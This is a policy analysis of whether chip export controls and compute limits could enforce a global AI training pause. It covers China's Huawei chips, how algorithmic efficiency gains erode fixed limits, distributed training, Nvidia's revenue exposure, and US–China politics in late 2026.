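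If true, the claim matters for a strict pause. A cluster of that size has the rated computing power of about 800 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training in about four days, and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ for a whole training run in about five weeks. But post-training starts from a finished base model, so the experiment is not evidence that Ascend chips can handle pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities.

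DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, would test that. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several people in the industry, that DeepSeek planned to pretrain V5 on Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) relays the report and notes that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the core hardware and 2027 as the likely date.

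Later that month, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Hindustan Times, that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. They said it had limited its chatbot since mid-November to free up computing power for training. The accounts are consistent if training began in the autumn, but they all come from unnamed people, none of whom said the run had succeeded.

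China may already have enough Ascend chips in one place for a large training run. Huawei has installed many of its latest chips at a site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 is about as powerful as 700,000 H100s, Horinger has the equivalent of around 49,000. That would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in two months at 40% utilisation, or four months at 20%, if nothing else were running there.

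### How far ahead the United States could be in 2030

Rhodium Group compares all the computing installed in the United States with all the computing that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. Its December 2026 forecasts already differ greatly for 2027 depending on whether Chinese firms can rent through American cloud providers or face strict controls.

If President Trump allows rental as part of a deal with China, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027, then shrinks to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how quickly Chinese chip production grows.

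Strict controls, including withdrawing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, raise the 2027 lead from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the lead is 17 times if Chinese growth is slow, but only 5 times if it is quick.

So the outcome in 2027 depends mostly on enforcement, while by 2030 it depends mostly on Chinese factories. To cut America's lead in computing power from 12 times to 5 times in three years, China would need a growth factor 2.4 times America's. If American computing power quadrupled, China's would have to grow nearly tenfold.

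Growth like that is possible, but it would take a lot of memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. That assumes 2 million memory wafers a month in all, well above the 1.4 million in some other estimates.

Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the United States from fully committing to either policy.

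Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency in AI chips can be misleading, because domestic chipmakers' share of supply would rise if imports stopped, even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before. UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, while Morgan Stanley expects 76% in 2030.

How much computing power China has now is also disputed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, including rented chips, but claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. IFP put the figure at 4.6 million in October. Another ChinaTalk estimate that month put Chinese-designed chips at about one million H100-equivalents. Even one million would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

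### Why Chinese models are only about six months behind

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than these computing figures suggest. IFP estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute for training as China. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so that lead equals about 21 months of growth. But IFP puts the lag between models at about 6.5 months, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that IFP got about 13 months when it compared models' scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Both estimates are well short of 21 months, so something is helping Chinese developers keep up.

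The lag also varies by skill. A joint US–UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks, which would be among the main concerns in a pause.

IFP attributes about half of the 13 months to copying by distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have caught Chinese developers doing this. According to VOA, Moonshot denies that distillation improved Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design. The 6.5-month difference between the 13-month and 6.5-month figures doesn't show whether copying or better methods closed the gap. Epoch AI's comparison of MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that the answer varies by company.

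Rented and smuggled chips explain less of this gap, because they are part of the computing Chinese developers already have. They matter more for whether China could manage without American technology. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing, but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips. If DePue is right, the small lag is poor evidence that China could keep up on Huawei chips alone.

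Losing access to rented chips would slow China down, but not immediately. ChinaTalk expects China's frontier computing to be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10% of its rented computing that the Remote Access Rule stops. If the rule stopped half of it, the delay would be five or six months. The effect on China's models might be smaller, because developers could still copy others' work.

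China could still use more efficient methods after a crackdown on copying and the loss of American chips. If those methods are the main reason its lag is small, withholding chips would hold China back much less than the computing figures suggest.

### What 2027 could settle

The most informative result would be a strong V5 with a technical report that listed which chips DeepSeek used, how many, and how long the training run lasted. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on domestic chips. If V5 came close to the best American models after pretraining only on Huawei's Ascend chips, chip controls would no longer reliably keep China from large training runs during a pause. If DeepSeek returned to Nvidia, as it did with R2, that would suggest Huawei's software and networks still aren't ready, however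 many chips Huawei makes. A good model trained on both companies' chips would be weak evidence either way unless DeepSeek disclosed which ones it used for pretraining.

Huawei's output in 2027 will also show how much it depended on foreign memory. Epoch AI's forecast implies that once the stockpile is gone, Huawei must use more Chinese HBM, smuggle in more foreign HBM or make more chips without HBM. If it shipped a million or more chips with Chinese HBM, that would mean CXMT had improved its yield much faster than expected, and Rhodium Group's fast-growth case would look more likely. If most of the new chips used slower memory, the total number of chips would overstate how much training they could do.

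The lag itself will be harder to interpret, because the crackdown on copying coincided with the limits on rented chips. Chan expects copying to matter more for small updates and rented chips to matter more for new flagships. If updates fall behind first, that would suggest copying had helped more. If updates keep pace but new flagships are late or disappointing, the chip shortage is the likelier cause. If the lag is still about six months after a year of strict enforcement, Chinese developers probably rely more on their own methods than IFP thinks.

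## How much computing a frontier model will need as methods improve

Chip controls can stop a developer from training a dangerous model only while training takes more chips than the developer can get outside the controls, and better algorithms and training data keep reducing the number needed. Suppose a company has smuggled in 5,000 H100s and wants to train a model that takes 32,000 of them for 90 days. If better methods cut the computing needed sixfold in a year, the company could train the model about a year later with the chips it already has.

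Supporters of governing AI through chips accept this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes four institutions based on control of chips, but says large advances in algorithms or in training across many sites would make the case for them much weaker. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) says a limit on training compute works only if every model that can be trained below it is harmless.

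### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls in a year. The best-known estimates are that it falls by a factor of about 3, 6 or 60.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. It covers only pretraining, and its data end in 2023, before the arrival of "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering.

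*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. It uses just 12 of Meta's Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute, then attributes any further improvement over time to better methods. As a check, a direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave a central estimate of a factor of 10 each year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

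The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. For each of several capability levels, he measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using weights he chose himself was about 60. He forecasts a factor of 20 a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

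The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance can fall quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run.

The estimates differ partly because Scher measures catch-up, which includes whatever later models learn from earlier ones, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude distilled models, which are trained to copy a more capable model, from its main estimate. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Because distillation needs a more capable model to copy, the catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon someone could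 reproduce an existing model than when a developer with few chips could build something new.

The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million times a year. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's result depended on a few models whose developers had used far more compute than they needed. Scher removed two of them and still got a median of 16, although the average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. He agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up.

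Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A decade of improvements might make training only 20 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but thousands or tens of thousands of times as efficient when extrapolated to 10²³. If this pattern holds, developers restricted to small runs would benefit much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any limit proposed for a pause.

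Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year across all training, with an 80% chance the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, which would help explain how models improved so much while their basic design changed little.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

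If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log 100 ÷ log g years to fall a hundredfold. The table starts with a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Its last column shows when 16 H100s, the most MIRI would allow outside monitored sites, could train a model with that capability in 90 days.

| Fall in compute each year | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
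|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep that capability out of reach for about four years. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, the limit might fail before governments finish negotiating it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

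These figures assume that methods keep improving at a steady rate, that the improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, and that the developer trying to get around the pause has access to them. They don't account for faster chips, which would shorten the times in the last column. They also assume that a dangerous model initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If it takes ten times as much, every limit lasts another 2.1 years at the slowest rate in the table, but only about seven months at the fastest.

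A pause might slow progress in methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago review that found the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Without large runs, researchers would have trouble telling which ideas work. If a pause cut progress from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 2, the compute needed would take 6.6 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 2.6.

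But progress might not slow much. According to Epoch AI, models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Researchers could continue some of that work on small clusters. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would also need some restrictions on research.

Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep blocking equally capable models. The lower limit would cover many more developers. Ordinary AI regulation is under pressure to raise its thresholds instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold for stricter rules from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

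Better monitoring could make a low limit easier to enforce, but it may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If the computing needed for a frontier model falls sixfold each year, the hundredfold fall would happen before then.

### Training across many sites

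Developers may not need to put all their chips in one place. In the simplest form of training across sites, each site has a copy of the model, works through different data and calculates how to adjust the weights. The sites combine these adjustments, called gradients, before continuing. The gradients include one number for every weight in the model, so exchanging them at every step requires very fast connections between sites.

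Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish a developer that links several clusters from a community that pools its computers over the internet. Linking clusters is already practical. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

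Sites that size would be easy to find, since even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 45 megawatts, so if it were split evenly across ten linked sites, each would draw about 4.5 megawatts. If the sites were in several countries, each government would see only part of the run.

Training over the internet is much harder. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train if the participating sites exchanged full gradients at every step over ordinary home connections. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer and by compressing what it sends. In one experiment, sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps with little loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight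 wastes about a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site.

By December 2025, the largest known training runs distributed over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at most about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. There may have been larger ones. Clark (2025) reported a "100b" run in *Import AI 418*, presumably a model with 100 billion parameters, but the compute used can't be determined from a model's size alone.

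Compute in these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade, but they could exceed a fixed compute limit without catching up. Starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, another year of 20-fold growth would take them past 10²⁵ and a second year past 10²⁶.

The main obstacle to keeping up that growth is getting enough chips. The largest active network Epoch AI found could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, but would need three and a half years for 10²⁶. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An illegal network could not recruit openly as Folding@home did, so a developer training in secret would probably have to buy its own chips and hide them at many sites.

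MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to make that harder by limiting memory as well as computing power. It would require registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Those figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments.

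*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and examining financial records. The more sites an operation has, the more technicians and suppliers could expose it. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might disguise it.

### Running models and open releases

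A limit on training does not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of sixteen H100s. Someone could therefore run such a model even under MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips.

A government also cannot reliably undo a release. Once developers have published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy. Barnett argues that even if a developer keeps the weights private, nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models distilled from American ones and then released openly would spread dangerous capabilities beyond any one government's control. That is true of any open release, whether or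 not the model was distilled.

People can also improve an existing model without a large training run. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. A developer could therefore download an open model and make it much more capable on a small cluster. MIRI's separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent this, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it on chips they did not know about.

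Some of the gains come from running models for longer. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by using more compute on its answer, and that compute does not count as training. Developers also run models to produce training data for other models, and usually leave that compute out of the training total. A pause would need to count it, or a developer could stay below the limit by doing much of the work in advance. A model that could automate AI research would be a greater problem, because running it could speed up the search for more efficient training methods.

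Chips still limit how widely people can use a model. Running one copy takes only a few chips, but serving a large company or running a large number of AI agents takes many more. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Withholding chips could therefore limit how many copies of a dangerous model someone could run, though a few copies might be enough for a serious cyberattack.

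### Why the leaders still want more chips

The best argument that chip controls will remain useful is that leading developers have kept using more compute even as their methods improved. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Belfield cites a 2024 forecast that another 10,000-fold increase, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, was possible by 2030. A company that can train a model with a tenth of the chips will usually want to use all of its chips to train a better one. If the newest methods also work best in large runs, having fewer chips is an even greater disadvantage.

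This is a good reason to expect chip controls to slow companies competing at the frontier. It would also help a pause if the first truly dangerous model needed far more compute than any model so far. If such a model took 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP today and better methods cut that requirement sixfold each year, it would take nearly seven years to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give governments time to build the monitoring they lack.

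However, if today's frontier models are already close to dangerous, the leaders' demand for chips offers little protection. A small developer would only need to reach a fixed level of capability, which takes less computing every year, rather than match the newest American model.

### What would show how long a limit lasts

Two predictions of how quickly better methods reduce training compute are now due to be checked. In late 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on a widely used index of AI benchmarks after training with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³. If the least compute used to reach 65 is near 10²⁴ FLOP, that would suggest the compute needed falls about 4-fold a year, while a figure near 6 × 10²² would support Scher's estimate of 60-fold. A fair comparison would have to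 use the 2025 version of the index and include any compute spent on teacher models.

A better test would train old and new designs side by side in much larger runs than Gundlach and colleagues could do. If the advantage of the new methods shrank sharply below 10²⁴ FLOP, a low limit could last much longer than the table suggests. If small runs gained as much as large ones, governments would have to plan for frequent cuts to the limit.

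Researchers also need to know how fast methods improve when large experiments stop. Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips may provide some evidence, but they can still learn from new American models, and nobody would be training new frontier models under a worldwide pause. For distributed training, the most useful result would be a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the internet, with enough detail published to compare it with an ordinary run of the same size.

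None of these tests would show how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Regular tests of the best models trained below the limit would at least give some warning. If those models began to match the cyber or research abilities that led governments to impose the pause, the limit would already be too high.

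## What the controls cost and whether Washington would use them for a pause

Refusing to sell AI chips to China costs American companies little now, because customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply. A worldwide pause on training could cost far more, since it would affect the customers who buy nearly all the chips. The US government has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times since 2025, and President Trump says he will not slow AI down.

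### Denying China and pausing everyone

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2% of the total. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing in China.

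Counting only direct sales understates the cost, because Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the Remote Access Rule and the new licensing requirements could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 10 to 14% of a year's data-centre revenue at the current rate. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not suffer because the backlog of orders was so large. Both could be right if Jefferies counted only the lost orders, since Nvidia can sell a chip refused to one buyer to the next while there is a queue.

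A worldwide pause might shorten the queue itself. The companies exposed to it are much larger than Nvidia's Chinese business:

| Quarterly revenue in 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China | 2.4 |
| Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies | 60.1 |
| Nvidia's other data-centre sales | 47.5 |
| TSMC, all products | about 39 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, HBM only | about 16 |

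The split of Nvidia's data-centre sales comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The TSMC figure is derived from TrendForce's estimates for the second quarter, and the memory figure is Bernstein's for the third. The rows overlap because Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers out of its revenue.

How much of this revenue a pause would remove depends on why customers buy the chips. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. If all of Nvidia's data-centre customers divided theirs the same way, and the research half of demand vanished, Nvidia would lose about $54 billion a quarter, more than 20 times its licensed sales to China. The real loss would probably be smaller, since most customers do less training than OpenAI and could use spare chips to run existing models. But some companies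 are buying chips for models that do not exist yet, and might cancel their orders if nobody could train those models.

Suppliers would share the loss. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity by the end of October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts. If demand fell, Nvidia would pay for parts it could not use, or its suppliers would be left with factories built for orders that never came. A pause needs the help of the Taiwanese and South Korean governments, which would have to weigh those losses.

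A pause that allowed normal chip sales, on condition that nobody used the chips for forbidden training, would cost much less than the export ban in Sanders's data-centre bill, which would stop most foreign sales.

### Retaliation from Beijing

China can retaliate against controls by withholding materials that other countries need. In October 2025, it responded to the new Affiliates Rule with sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

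The Chinese rules copied two American techniques. Like the de minimis rule, they covered foreign-made goods with a small share of Chinese content, but the threshold was 0.1% of the product's value instead of 25% or 10%. A Dutch company could have needed Beijing's permission to export a $100 million machine that contained $100,000 worth of Chinese rare earths. Like the foreign direct product rule, the Chinese rules also covered certain goods that foreigners made with Chinese technology.

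Both governments shelved their measures under a trade truce that they have since extended to 10 January 2027. This was a success for China, because Washington gave up a new control within weeks. The concession is also the best evidence that the United States will trade away a restriction it has described as necessary for national security.

Beijing's response to the Remote Access Rule was milder. On 17 November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for American law that applies abroad.

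The next day Xi Jinping gave Trump a lavish welcome in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Chinese officials see Trump as their best protection against further controls and so have a reason to show restraint over rare earths.

That restraint may not last. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment are likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation once the new Congress meets in January, including renewed Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

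China would have much less reason to retaliate against a pause it had agreed to. If Washington tried to impose one through export controls alone, it would have to expect China to restrict materials that American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers all use.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker Hopper chip, to stay within American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

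The H200 is much more powerful. It has the same computing power as an H100, with more and faster memory. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and on 13 January 2026 BIS changed its policy from a presumption that it would refuse licences to a case-by-case review. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the conditions, which went well beyond checks on remote users:

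- The chips sold to China and Macau had to have less than half the total computing power of those sold to American customers for use in the United States.
- Sales could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.

The next day Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips entering the United States, with exemptions for chips that would be used there. Chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, so the government could collect the tariff on them. On $2.4 billion of sales, it would have raised at most $600 million. That is a small sum for Washington, but collecting it is awkward when the government also says the chips are a security risk.

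The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Mayer Brown noted reports in January that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

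The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $31,000 each, the chips would cost $18.6 billion, nearly eight times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. Some of the sales may have fallen in earlier quarters, or Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips as sold. The smaller deliveries matter for a pause either way, because 10,000 H200s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about a month.

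On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery before that. The administration never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, though Trump suggested in November that it might in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

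### Does selling chips create leverage?

Huang argues that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. The financier Louis-Vincent Gave, quoted in The Korea Times, compared the approach to that of a drug dealer who hopes to "hook" a customer and gain power over him.

The H200 episode is strong evidence that the Chinese government will not let China become dependent on American chips. If the Hong Kong figure is right, the government held up chips with about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026, at a time when Chinese developers were short of chips. Amodei predicted something like this in January 2026, when he wrote that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that sales would only help it in the meantime. He was arguing against selling chips to China, The Korea Times reports.

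Chinese companies, however, wanted the chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the Remote Access Rule "sets everyone back in China". So these companies depend on American computing, and Washington can hurt them by withdrawing it. But it restricted rentals without asking for anything in return, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have accepted a limit on training to keep that access.

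Ten Chinese companies received approval under a rule that required customer checks, which suggests that some would accept American conditions on how they use chips. The Chinese government might still forbid them to accept a limit on training.

Huang's supporters could fairly object that Washington has never properly tested his approach. Within about five months, the US government blocked the H20, allowed it again and demanded a share of the proceeds, so Chinese buyers had good reason not to plan around the next American chip.

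### What Trump has been willing to do

Trump said in September that the United States would not slow AI down. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, CNA reports. The same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety and would work on them together. He may therefore accept light rules and some exchange of information, but a binding international limit on training is close to what he says he opposes.

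He is also willing to adjust chip controls for the sake of relations with Xi. He put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen meeting, explaining, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." His cabinet is divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November about delays at the Commerce Department, and the Treasury then directed the writing of the Remote Access Rule, which Commerce issued.

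Commerce acted even more slowly against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed an Entity List designation for months despite pressure from Bessent. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November, after the case became a public scandal.

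#### The removal and return of Nvidia's chief executive

Huang resigned on 12 November. Within a week, BIS had issued the Remote Access Rule and Nvidia had stopped its licensed sales to China. BIS had probably been preparing such a detailed rule before he left, but he had been the industry's leading opponent of chip controls and had a close relationship with Trump.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but six days later it did. TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit* reports that senior US officials had assured the directors that his return posed no national security risk. Trump had lobbied for him, and told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price started dropping, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang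 denies that the president pressured the board.

The same president seems very unlikely to cut Nvidia's sales by tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Nvidia's share price also affects the wider stock market. On 1 December its shares rose by 3.4% in early trading and did more than any other company's to lift the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026). A strict pause might cause a large enough fall in Nvidia's shares to affect millions of pension savers.

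A frightening enough incident could still change Trump's mind, as the scandal changed chip policy within days.

#### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and stricter controls on China now have support in both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged in testimony on 1 December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Meeks plans public hearings from January. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness". Mast's AI Overwatch bill would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed advanced chips for China and six other countries.

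These lawmakers mostly want to keep China behind, which gives them a reason to keep American developers training. Support for a pause is more likely to come from the public backlash against data centres, which Rhodium Group describes as part of the background to the Democratic victory. But voters who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills may back a moratorium on building them without caring what happens in France or China.

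The result makes tighter chip controls more likely in 2027 but raises the odds of a pause enforced abroad by much less. Trump has two years left in office and can veto bills.

### Talks with China

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The September meeting produced the AI safety channel and, by the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", but neither limits what anyone may train.

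The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the talks, even though the Remote Access Rule took effect that day. That account said the two sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI and quoted Xi as saying that they should keep AI "always under human control".

That sentence could be the start of a common position, since supporters of a pause fear loss of control, but it could equally be said without any commitment to act.

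Officials were also expected to hold a first dialogue on AI safety. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that such talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because China sees an internal fight in the US and doesn't know whom it can talk to. That uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle than any single chip rule, because an agreement on inspections would take years of work between officials who trust each other to speak for their governments.

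### Why a pause could look like containment

Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether the United States restricts chips because it fears superintelligence or because it wants to win. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and its allies as wanting the tightest possible controls so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. A government that cared only about staying ahead would impose the same controls.

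While American developers keep training, competition is the more natural motive to assume. In the Global Times article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong describes US policy as "technological containment". Global Times is a state newspaper, but American officials give Chinese readers plenty of support for that view. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended controls on chipmaking equipment by saying that America's lead "has to be sustained".

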